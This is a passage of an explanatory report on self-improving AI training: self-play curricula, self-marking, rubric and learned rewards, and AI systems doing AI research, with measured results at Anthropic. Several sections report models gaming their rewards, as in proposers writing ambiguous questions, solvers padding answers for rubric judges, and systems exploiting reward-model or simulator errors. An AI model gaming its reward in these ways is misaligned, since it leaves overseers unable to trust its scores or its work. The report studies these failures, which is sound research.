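
The usual warning signs, such as the spread of rewards and the variety of wording, went up and down without predicting the fall. The team therefore proposed measuring how much new information each round contains. After each round, they train a small language model, with 160 million parameters, on that round's questions and answers. They then measure its average loss per token on the same text and on the next round's text:

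information gain = loss on the new round − loss on the previous round

Suppose, for illustration, that the small model's loss is 1.20 on the old text. If its loss on the new text is 1.50, the gain is 0.30, and the new round contains patterns that the old one didn't. If its loss on the new text is 1.21, the gain is 0.01, and the solver is about to repeat what it has just practised. In the 15-round run, the measure reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked.

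If the small model fitted the old text perfectly, the measure would equal the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rounds (how different they are) plus the change in entropy (how varied each round is). A round whose questions have changed can therefore score zero if they have also become less varied. The measure would also wrongly count a batch of garbled questions as highly informative, because nonsense is hard to predict.

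Their remedy, ATRI, gives more weight to unfamiliar questions and answers, and stops training once the gain has been below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row. It raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average on the seven mathematics tests to 53.6, compared with 48.9 for R-Zero. Most of the benefit came from stopping in time, which avoids the decline but doesn't make the improvement last longer.

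All six methods that the team ran for 15 rounds on this model showed the same rise, plateau and decline. The paper lists Absolute Zero, which has a verifier, among its comparison methods. If the result holds up, correct marking isn't enough to keep a model improving, because a verifier can keep the answers right even as the tasks become repetitive.

### Bad questions that pay well

"How many whole numbers are there between 1 and 10?" has two reasonable answers, 8 and 10, depending on whether the ends count. If the solver's answers split evenly between them, *p* is 0.5 and the proposer gets the full reward. The formula was meant to reward questions at the edge of the solver's ability, but it rewards unclear ones just as much. Writing unclear questions is then a form of reward hacking by the proposer, and RL will reinforce it.

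Li, Huang and colleagues measured how often it happens in R-Zero. They drew 200 questions from each round and had a much stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, judge whether each was valid. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. The filter meant to pick out good training questions lowered the share further, as only 27.6% of the fifth-round questions that passed it were valid. This is because the filter selects questions whose answers show moderate agreement, which excludes clear, easy questions but can let ambiguous ones through.

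They also tested whether invalid questions harm the solver. They had GPT-5.6-Sol repair the 507 invalid questions in a set of 1,273. A model trained on the repaired set averaged 49.9 on the mathematics tests, compared with 46.5 for one trained on the original set.

Proposers can also repeat questions without being penalized. R-Zero checks for repetition by comparing the wording of questions within a single batch. A puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits can therefore return as one about cars and their wheels, and any question can return in a later round. Li, He and colleagues found that the penalty fell during training while actual repetition rose. Li, Huang and colleagues examined a sample of 200 questions from the fifth round and found that three types made up 59.5% of them. The wording check had split the largest type into 22 clusters, so the penalty for each was small.

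*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) explains that topics narrow because the model's knowledge is fixed, which makes the proposer drift towards familiar material. In *Learning What to Practice*, Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe another symptom, in which the proposer lengthens questions with story text that doesn't make them harder.

Several teams have proposed remedies in 2026, and each changes what the proposer earns or which questions the solver sees.

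**R-Diverse** has a code-writing model turn each question into a short program with neutral variable names, so that the questions about chickens and cars produce nearly the same code. It then compares each program with the programs for all earlier questions and reduces the reward for questions whose programs are similar. The 4-billion-parameter model kept improving for five rounds and reached 52.6, compared with R-Zero's best of 49.1.

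**R-Quest**, from *Questioning the Questions*, first trains the solver to answer "invalid" when a question is flawed, using labels from GPT-5.6-Sol. It also compares each new question with eight others from its batch and rejects it if any is of the same type. A question has a 43% chance of passing if 10% of the batch is of its type (0.9⁸), and a 6% chance if 30% is. After ten rounds, R-Quest's model scored 5.75 points higher than at the start, while R-Zero's scored 11.57 points lower.

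*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) introduces **Prism**, which divides mathematics into 128 topic areas and gives the proposer larger rewards for questions in neglected ones. It multiplies the reward for difficulty by 1 + 5e^(−n/m), where *n* is how often the proposer has recently visited the area and *m* is the average over all areas. The multiplier is 6 for an area with no recent visits and about 1.25 for one with three times the average. Prism scored about 4 points higher than R-Zero on each of two mathematics tests.

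**DiagEvo**, from *Learning What to Practice*, has a separate model compare the solver's failed attempts with ones that match the majority answer, and keep a list of recurring errors. The proposer then writes questions aimed at those errors. DiagEvo also drops questions on which the two most common answers are nearly tied, since the vote could easily have gone the other way. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with DiagEvo averaged 72.3% on five mathematics tests, compared with 67.8% for R-Zero.

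These results show that the decline isn't inevitable over ten rounds, but they are weaker evidence of lasting growth. R-Quest's best score in the first five rounds was 5.47 points above the start, so the next five rounds added less than 0.3 points. R-Diverse is also listed among the methods compared in the 15-round study, where every method tested eventually declined.

Nearly all the remedies also bring something in from outside the loop. R-Quest needs labels from a far stronger model, and Prism takes its map of topics from 12,500 human-written problems. DiagEvo's separate model has had post-training that the solver lacks. When Wang and colleagues added selected outside problems after their loop had stopped, the score rose another 2.1 points, to 55.7, so the model could still learn even though the loop had run out of useful problems to give it.

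### Judging has to be easier than answering

A model can improve by marking its own work only if it judges answers better than it writes them. Suppose 30% of its answers are right and, when marking them, it accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, it accepts 24 right and 28 wrong, so 46% of the accepted answers are right, and training on them should help. If it accepted the same share of right and wrong answers, the accepted set would still be 30% right, and training on it would teach the model nothing about correctness.

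The difference between the two abilities also limits how much the loop can improve the model. Training removes the errors that the judge can detect and leaves the rest, so each round has fewer errors it can correct. Majority voting also judges answers, by whether they agree, and it fails in the same way once the answers agree on the remaining errors.

Qi and colleagues, most of them at Google, measured this limit using logic puzzles in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies. For example, A says "B is a liar" and B says "We both tell the truth". If B were truthful, A would be truthful too, but then B would be a liar. So B is lying and A is telling the truth. Checking a proposed solution against each statement is easier than finding one, and a program can generate puzzles with exact answers and any number of people.

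They gave Gemma 3 models puzzles without the answers. The model wrote several solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution several times, and training then made the accepted solutions more likely than the rejected ones. In a variant, the model revised rejected solutions after its own feedback, and the training pairs were a rejected solution and an accepted revision. For comparison, the team trained the same models using the true answers to decide which solutions were right. The training puzzles had two or three people, and the tests had two to eight:

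| Model | Before training | Best result from self-marking | True labels | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% | 13% |
| 4 billion parameters | 31.0% | 42.2% | 46.6% | 72% |
| 12 billion parameters | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% | 87% |

The smallest model's judgments were too inaccurate for it to learn much from them, and its revisions often made correct solutions wrong. The largest model did nearly as well as with true labels, and the remaining difference is within the variation between test runs.

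More rounds helped the 4-billion-parameter model, but by less each time. Its accuracy went from 31.0% to 40.7%, then 43.3%, then 44.1%. Moving from easy puzzles to harder ones took it to 44.8%, the best closed-loop result, while the same two stages with true labels reached 53.3%. The team also mixed the two kinds of marking:

| Marking of easy puzzles (2–3 people) | Marking of harder puzzles (4–5 people) | Accuracy |
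|---|---|---|
| Self | Self | 44.8% |
| True labels | Self | 48.0% |
| Self | True labels | 53.3% |
| True labels | True labels | 53.3% |

Marking its own answers to the easy puzzles did not lower the model's final performance, provided that it had true labels for the harder ones. Before training, it could already solve 62% of the easy puzzles but only 31% of the harder ones. Self-marking therefore worked best where the model was already fairly good and had the least room to improve.

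The 12-billion-parameter result comes from a single stage of training on easy puzzles. At that stage, the 4-billion-parameter model was also fairly close to the true-label result, 4.4 points behind, but the gap grew to 8.5 points when harder puzzles were introduced. The larger model might have fallen behind in the same way.

Self-marking did little to raise the model's chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 32 attempts, so it mostly made the model more reliable on puzzles it could already solve. It also worked less well on other kinds of problems. After training on 20,000 reasoning problems, many of which had no answer a program could check, the 4-billion-parameter model gained 1.6 points on one mathematics test and 2.9 on another. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't tell a plausible but flawed argument from a sound one, though the training problems also differed from the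 tests in other ways.

### From small models to frontier ones

The largest model any of these teams trained has 30 billion parameters, and most have 4 to 8 billion. Some of the results probably depend on model size.

Among the three sizes that Huang and colleagues tested, larger models peaked later before declining, so there is no reason to expect a frontier model to peak at round 4. Better judging could delay the decline further. The 1-billion-parameter model failed at self-marking and the 12-billion-parameter one nearly succeeded, and a frontier model is a much better judge than either. But it would also be working on much harder problems, and any delay would depend on how well it judges the ones it can't yet solve reliably.

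The gains may also be smaller for frontier models, which have already been through large amounts of RL. Most of the experiments began with base models, which have a lot to gain from almost any training on reasoning. Absolute Zero's gains grew with model size, which is some evidence against this, but that trend is based on three models, the largest with 14 billion parameters.

Remedies that rely on a stronger model are the least likely to transfer to the strongest models. GPT-5.6-Sol can identify which of a 4-billion-parameter model's questions make no sense, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger one to use and would have to rely on people, verifiers or the model's own judgement.

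Other weaknesses don't depend on size. A majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the answers share, and a proposer rewarded for disagreement can always get the reward by asking an ambiguous question. Narrow topics seem to be a problem for large models too. Yu, Mou and colleagues asked several models to write 1,000 queries each with no examples to follow, and estimated how many distinct kinds of query each set contained. DeepSeek-V4's set contained about 12 and GPT-5.5's about 11, while a set of just 175 human-written instructions contained about 20. Prompting with examples from the whole human set raised the number to 29. Nobody had trained these models as proposers, and a reward for novelty might make their queries more varied, but without one a frontier model would start its own curriculum with a narrow range of tasks.

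## Tasks with no automatic check

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and for much valuable work that score is hard to get. A company may learn within a year or two whether a new manager was a good choice, but it never learns how the other candidates would have done. A good research proposal can fail through bad luck, and no test suite can measure the quality of an essay. Educating Silicon's *Where is the world rich in feedback?*, an essay written soon after the release of o1, noted this effect in that model, which had improved enormously in mathematics and code but little or not at all in writing.

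When a task has no automatic check, developers can build a substitute, rely on skills carrying over from checkable tasks, or let the system act in the world and measure what happens.

### Scores learned from human preferences

The standard substitute is a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. People compare many pairs of answers, and training adjusts the network's scores to fit their choices using this formula:

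P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 73%. The reward model can then score millions of new answers, far more than people could read, and RL uses the scores as rewards.

But the scores contain errors, and training towards a high score favours answers whose errors raise their scores. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. If a model writes 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, on average only half of its lead in score over a typical answer comes from higher quality. RL can do worse, because it moves the model towards answers unlike any that people compared, whose scores may contain larger errors. For instance, DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming.

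Even a perfect reward model would reproduce the raters' blind spots. *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. The expert commentators were sure it was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win. Human raters might have rated the move badly, and training on their ratings would have made such moves rarer.

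### Marking against a list

A rubric scores an answer on specific criteria rather than on an overall impression. For a report on a bridge collapse, the criteria might include giving the date, naming the cause and explaining why inspectors missed it. A language model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the share of criteria met. The designer can also give more important criteria more weight. An answer that meets three of five equally weighted criteria earns 0.6. This partial credit means a model trained with GRPO can learn from a group of answers even when none is perfect.

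In *SCOPE*, Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on about 9,000 prompts collected by other researchers. A copy of each starting model marked the answers using rubrics from a frontier model. Average scores on eight tests of research, planning, advice and writing rose by 3.8 to 9.0 points. However, two of the three models got worse at creative writing, with Qwen3-8B's score falling from 24.9 to 21.0.

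Rubrics are also open to reward hacking, because language models tend to give longer answers higher marks. Kwan and colleagues therefore reduced the reward for very long answers in SCOPE, their self-play method. When they removed this penalty, Qwen3-8B began shortening its reasoning to leave room for longer answers. By the third round, its average score had fallen to 32.8, below its starting score of 37.7. After two rounds it was still doing about as well as the version with the penalty, so a shorter experiment would have missed the problem.

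### Self-play with a rubric

SCOPE does not need people to collect prompts. A proposer reads a Wikipedia article and writes a task from it, such as a long question or a planning exercise. A frozen copy of the starting model, acting as judge, writes a rubric from the same article. The solver sees only the task, so it has to search for the information. The proposer's reward has the same shape as R-Zero's and is highest when the solver's answers meet half of the rubric's criteria on average.

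| Model | Start | Trained on collected prompts | SCOPE, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 33.4 | 30.9 | 33.0 | 34.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 39.0 | 35.8 | 37.9 | 38.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 41.5 | 39.7 | 41.9 | 43.1 |

SCOPE roughly matched training on the collected prompts, and it improved creative writing in all three models, perhaps because its own tasks included writing. When Kwan and colleagues stopped updating the proposer after the first round, the tasks became too easy, so Qwen3-8B gained only 0.8 points over the next two rounds instead of 3.4.

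For two of the three models, each round added less than the one before, and for all three the last round added the least. This fits the "shrinking gains" row. Part of the first round's gain came from learning the format for using the search tool. Another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded the tests, so some of the improvement may reflect preferences that language-model judges share. But the models also gained 7.8 to 13.8 points on short factual questions, where such preferences matter less.

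The proposer can cheat too. Without a check that its tasks were specific and based on the article, it drifted towards generic tasks that had little to do with the article, and Qwen3-8B's average fell to 37.4, again slightly below its starting score.

Writing the rubric was harder than applying it. Changing the marking model's size from 4 to 32 billion parameters changed the average by at most 0.7 points. But using a 4-billion-parameter model to write the rubrics lowered the average by 2.8 points, because its criteria often left out specific facts and almost any answer on the topic could meet them. Writing the rubrics with a 32-billion-parameter model instead of an 8-billion-parameter one raised the average by only 0.5 points.

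SCOPE's judge can grade a solver that has become more capable than the judge, because the judge has the article and the solver doesn't. The judge loses this advantage when no document contains the answer, as when choosing a research project. Even when there is a document, the solver gets no credit for finding something true and important that the article omits, unless one of the criteria happens to cover it.

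### Self-play without a judge

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, a project with the same lead author as R-Zero, tried to do without a judge. The proposer writes a request and a short hint. The solver answers without the hint, and the program then calculates how much less likely that same answer would have been with the hint:

δ = average over the answer's tokens of (ln *p* without the hint − ln *p* with the hint)

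If the hint lowers every token's probability from 0.50 to 0.40, δ is ln(0.50/0.40) ≈ 0.22. The proposer's reward is δ minus penalties for long hints and repetitive questions. A high δ is meant to show that the question was hard and the hint supplied something the solver lacked.

The solver also answers each question with the hint. Training then makes the hinted answer more likely than the unaided one when the solver has no hint. The program uses only the half of the pairs with the lowest δ, partly because a hint that shifts the answer a lot may have revealed the solution.

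The table compares G-Zero with R-Zero, which trains only on mathematics. Each instruction score is the average of the scores from four ways of marking the same test, and each mathematics score is the average of the results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME.

| Model and test | Start | R-Zero | G-Zero, round 1 | G-Zero, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, chat | 8.9 | 8.0 | 9.1 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, following instructions | 52.8 | 48.0 | 53.0 | 54.0 |
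| Qwen3-8B-Base, mathematics | 8.8 | 14.1 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, chat | 24.1 | 21.7 | 23.9 | 27.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, following instructions | 67.2 | 64.8 | 67.6 | 68.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mathematics | 3.2 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

G-Zero's gains are small but broad. Huang and colleagues describe them as compounding because Llama gained more in the second round than in the first. Most of Llama's second-round gain came from the chat test, and Qwen's chat score fell in that round. Neither model improved at mathematics after the first round. Two rounds are too few to show compounding, especially since R-Zero's decline took more than two rounds to appear.

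The method also cannot distinguish helpful hints from misleading ones. A hint that gives the wrong year for the bridge collapse would change the solver's answer too, and training would then favour the error. G-Zero avoids the limits of a judge by assuming that hinted answers are usually better, which a judge would have checked. Its mathematical guarantee depends on this assumption and weakens as more hinted answers turn out to be worse.

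### How much carries over from mathematics and code

Substitutes for automatic checks would matter less if training on checkable tasks improved everything else. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) measures this with a transferability index, the gain on other tasks as a percentage of the gain in mathematics. If mathematics improves by 20% and other tasks by 5%, the index is 25%. Models trained with RL consistently had a higher index than models fine-tuned on worked solutions, which often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning. This is probably because RL trains a model on its own answers and so disturbs its other abilities less.

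Whether training in one area helps in another depends on the subject. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) compares six areas. Mathematics, code and science improved when the model trained on other areas, while logic, simulation and questions about tables improved mainly when it trained on them directly. The hardest tasks gained almost nothing from training on other areas. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a 4-billion-parameter model. Its mathematics improved after training in any of four areas, but its logic and puzzle scores hardly changed after training in the others. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on puzzles helped with mathematics but not with programming.

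One explanation is that pretraining text contains a lot of mathematics, code and science, and almost any RL brings that knowledge out. If so, carry-over depends on what the model has already learned and will be weakest in subjects people have written little about.

These comparisons mostly use tests with right answers, so they provide little evidence about management or research judgement. R-Zero's results are more relevant. Its training raised Qwen3-8B-Base's score by 5.3 points in mathematics but lowered it by 4.8 in following instructions and 0.9 in chat. R-Zero's faulty labels may explain some of the loss, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero had correct labels and still lost 12 points on a test of following instructions.

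In small and medium-sized models, skills transfer between related kinds of reasoning, but open-ended work improves little and sometimes gets worse. It is unclear how far this holds for frontier models. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) still calls the extent of transfer "actively debated". Developers can avoid much of the damage by training on a mixture of areas, which improved overall reasoning with little interference in the six-area study. But this requires scored tasks in every area, including those with no automatic check.

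### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, think the scores should come from the world. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that high-quality human data is running out and can't contain discoveries nobody has made yet. A fixed method of generating synthetic data will help only until the system outgrows it. But a system's own experience gets more informative as the system improves, as in self-play.

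In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton propose systems that learn continuously over months or years, instead of handling one short conversation at a time. They also want rewards to be "grounded", meaning that they measure an action's consequences instead of an expert's opinion of it beforehand. People can still provide grounded rewards, for example by eating a cake and reporting how it tasted. An expert who only reads the recipe is predicting the taste.

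Silver and Sutton suggest turning a vague goal into a reward with a network that combines measurements to suit the user. For "improve my fitness", the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and it would be gradually adjusted based on the user's satisfaction. This removes the limit set by raters' judgement, but a measurement can still improve without progress towards the goal. A health assistant rewarded for a lower resting heart rate could recommend beta blockers, which lower it without making anyone fitter. Silver and Sutton expect user feedback to correct many such errors, though they acknowledge that it can't guarantee that the reward matches the goal perfectly. Corrections also come too late if the harm is serious or slow to appear.

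Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, is betting on this approach. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, Europe's largest seed round, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). The British government's investment fund, Sovereign AI, also invested and is providing access to the country's largest AI supercomputers (Sovereign AI, 2026). In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026).

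The company's plan is more radical than the 2025 essay. Silver and Sutton's examples of learning from experience included AlphaProof and DeepSeek-R1, both of which were first pretrained on human text. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, which Huang and Lin wrote on behalf of Sequoia, one of the lead investors, says the new system will use no pretraining or human data. They expect it to learn everything from motor skills to science by acting in "a world built to teach it".

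That makes the design of the world crucial. AlphaZero could start with random play because even random games of Go have a winner, but random attempts at proofs or programs almost never earn a reward. Ineffable's world would therefore need tasks that an untrained agent sometimes completes by chance, followed by a long series of slightly harder ones. It would also have to resemble the real world closely enough for the agent's skills to be useful there.

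Sutton's own view suggests this last requirement will be hard to meet. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he believes the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so a system must keep updating what it has learned. He co-founded a separate company, Oak Lab, to build such systems.

### Can language models discover anything new?

Silver said in a 2025 podcast, which Kahn quotes, that language models are powerful but constrained by human knowledge, and that going beyond that knowledge will need "a different type of method". The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* reports that he sees language models as fundamentally limited for this reason.

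This is false if it means that a language model can't discover anything new. In 2026, OpenAI's models solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, so they can't have copied the solutions from human text.

The results are at least compatible with a narrower version of this view, that discovery requires RL. Silver and Sutton objected mainly to training that relies on imitation and human ratings, and OpenAI's models had also been trained with RL, though outsiders can't tell how much it contributed. The results are harder to reconcile with the case for leaving out pretraining, since these models started from human text and evidently still went beyond it.

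Human data might still limit performance later on. AlphaGo Master, which started from human games, lost heavily to AlphaGo Zero, which trained without any. But Go is a game that a program can learn from scratch, and the two programs also differed in other ways.

The 2026 results also come from a subject where a proof checker or an expert can confirm an answer. They are weak evidence about discovery in history or economics, where a wrong idea can look convincing for decades.

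### When the score takes months

Scoring answers by real-world results can be slow, expensive and noisy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million scored answers. A laboratory running 100 day-long experiments at a time would need 145 years to produce as many results, and at $100 per experiment the total would be $530 million. Robots could be much quicker on short tasks. A thousand robots, each making one attempt a minute around the clock, would need less than four days if they didn't break down and something reset the scene and scored each attempt.

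Customers provide plenty of data, but each customer reveals little. Suppose 2% of a website's visitors buy something, and a better page raises this to 2.1%. By the usual statistical standards, detecting the difference takes more than 300,000 visitors for each version of the page. A large online shop can manage that in a day, but a firm with 50 clients on five-year contracts can't. Purchases and clicks are also imperfect measures of whether the customer was better off.

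Educating Silicon predicts that companies that own a good source of feedback will have an advantage, as Tesla has with data from its cars. If they keep that data to themselves, models from different companies may become good at different things.

A pretrained model should need far fewer trials than a network starting from nothing, which is another argument against Ineffable's approach in fields where trials are expensive. Simulators can also replace some trials. Silver and Sutton list solving a Rubik's cube with a robot hand and cooling data centres among the tasks that RL mastered with a simulator and a clear reward. But a system trained in a simulator can exploit the simulator's errors, just as it can exploit a reward model's, so people still have to test the result in reality. Even a very good simulation of biology probably wouldn't replace clinical trials, as Educating Silicon points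 out, though it might mean fewer of them fail.

Silver and Sutton suggest that such delays could naturally slow AI self-improvement, since even a drug designed with AI needs lengthy trials. AI research itself is slowed less, because a small training run can show within hours whether a change to the algorithm lowers the loss. Finding out whether the change still helps at a thousand times the scale takes much longer.

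## AI systems that do AI research: what has been measured

AI companies increasingly use AI systems in the research that produces the next systems. Self-play changed only the parameters of AlphaZero's network, but a system that does AI research can rewrite the training program, select different data, build new practice environments or try another network design. Its successor then learns by the new method. If one method stops producing gains, the system can look for another.

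People have always done this work, and it can matter as much as the training itself. OpenAI Five's engineers used their final code and settings to train a much stronger version with far less compute. OpenAI Five could only play Dota 2, but if it had written that code itself, its gains would have led to further gains.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, hosted a workshop in July 2025. Its report, *When AI Builds AI*, uses "AI R&D automation" to mean any use of AI that speeds up AI research and development. Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" only for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Today's systems meet the first definition but not the second.

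### AlphaEvolve: a faster routine and a 1% saving

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is an early case with measured savings. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an automatic test that scores the result. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks some earlier versions of the program from a store, favouring high scores but keeping some variety, and puts them in a prompt.
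2. Google's Gemini language models propose changes to the code.
3. The test runs the changed program and scores it.
4. The store keeps the promising versions for later prompts.

The language models themselves don't change during this loop. Only the program improves. But some of the programs were ones that Google uses to train and run its models, and Google DeepMind's white paper *AlphaEvolve* (2025) gives the savings:

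| What AlphaEvolve improved | Result |
|---|---|
| The rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres | Recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, on average |
| A matrix multiplication routine used in training Gemini | 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% |
| An attention routine used in running a language model | About 32% faster |

The second row illustrates Amdahl's law, by which a large improvement to one part of a process can do little for the whole because the other parts take as long as before. Making a routine 23% faster saves about 19% of its running time. If that cut total training time by 1%, the routine must have taken up only about 5% of the total, so even reducing its running time to zero would have saved only that much.

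A 1% saving is worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but it is small compared with the extra compute companies buy. When training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by 1% in just over two days. The saving also happens only once, so Google would need a steady stream of such discoveries to change the rate of progress. According to the white paper, the gains were moderate and would take months to feed into the next version of AlphaEvolve.

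AlphaEvolve also needs an automatic test, so it is well suited to speeding up existing code but not to deciding what a research team should work on next.

### Which steps AI systems now do

A research project usually starts with an idea. Someone then writes code, prepares data or training environments, runs experiments, and works out what the results mean. AI systems have taken over these steps unevenly:

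| Step | Who does most of it in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Choosing problems and setting direction | People |
| Writing code | AI systems, with people directing and reviewing |
| Producing data and environments | AI systems produce much of the volume; people choose the sources and decide what to check |
| Running experiments towards a fixed goal | AI systems |
| Interpreting results and choosing the next step | Shared |

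Language models translated the problems that AlphaProof practised on and helped make the tests for DeepSeek-R1's programming problems, but people designed both projects.

For the other steps, most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which published internal figures in June 2026. As of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. Before Claude Code launched in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

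Claude has also become much better at experiments when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged about a 52-fold speed-up. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

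Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a gain in real training speed, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. AlphaEvolve's 23% gain, by contrast, was on code that expert engineers had already optimised. The comparison between models is more useful, and it shows a large improvement in eleven months.

In a harder test, Claude agents worked on the open research problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The measure was how much of a gap each method recovered, where the gap ran from the weak supervisor's own score to the strong model's score when trained on correct answers. If those scores were 60% and 80%, for example, a method that reached 70% would have recovered half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents proposed and tested their own hypotheses, shared their findings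 and recovered 97%, using about $18,000 of compute.

The agents worked a total of 800 hours, compared with about 80 for two people working ordinary weeks. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Even so, the agents designed every experiment, which is well beyond what AlphaEvolve did.

Judgement is harder to measure. Anthropic's researchers found 129 moments in real work sessions from January to March 2026 when a person pursued an unhelpful direction. They gave Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also given the session's outcome, compared each answer with the person's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's answer better in 51% of comparisons and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

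But the researchers had deliberately picked moments when the person made a poor choice. At 127 other moments when the person's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude can therefore often spot a researcher's poor choice, but the results give little reason to think it would improve on a strong one.

### Eight times the code

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. The extra code also includes work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years,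 but Anthropic would presumably never have spent that much of an engineer's time on them.

Thomas Kwa, writing in METR's *Notes*, estimates from the eightfold figure that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone have made individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive. That is a large effect, but much smaller than eightfold, and it concerns individual productivity, not how fast the models improve.

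Suppose an engineer used to spend half the day writing code and now does it eight times faster. The day's work then takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.56 of a day, a speed-up of about 1.8. This assumes the other half of the work hasn't grown, but eight times as much code may need eight times as much reviewing, and Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck. The company now also has Claude review every proposed change. In Anthropic's test on past changes, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website.

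A count of working code can also include many changes that aren't useful. METR found in March 2026 that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark. The agents couldn't respond to feedback as they would in an office, so this result overstates the problem for a company whose engineers direct the work.

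Asking people how much faster they have become isn't reliable either. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter reading of the claim, in which Anthropic would be equally happy to give up all AI help if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. It considers a benefit that large very unlikely.

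METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, in a risk report from February, for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". Anthropic meant that survey to support the opposite conclusion, that AI was not yet automating research, so these weaknesses can mislead in either direction.

Controlled experiments can measure how much AI speeds up developers, but they have become difficult to run. METR's first trial, with data from February to June 2025, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower. A second trial began that August. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why its results were unreliable. Developers had to do some tasks without AI, and a growing number refused to take part for that reason. Those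 who benefit most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't accurately time people who ran several AI agents at once.

The slowdown of 2025 is therefore a poor guide to the tools of late 2026, but it is still a good reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on code volume or people's impressions.

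### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best public evidence so far because it assesses how fast the models themselves improve. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR team was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and worked the same hours as 2.5 full-time employees. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free tokens, which they used mostly for data analysis.

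The data covered pretraining, RL, the compute used for each, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model, according to METR's list, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

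The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Estimate | Recent rate, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
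| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
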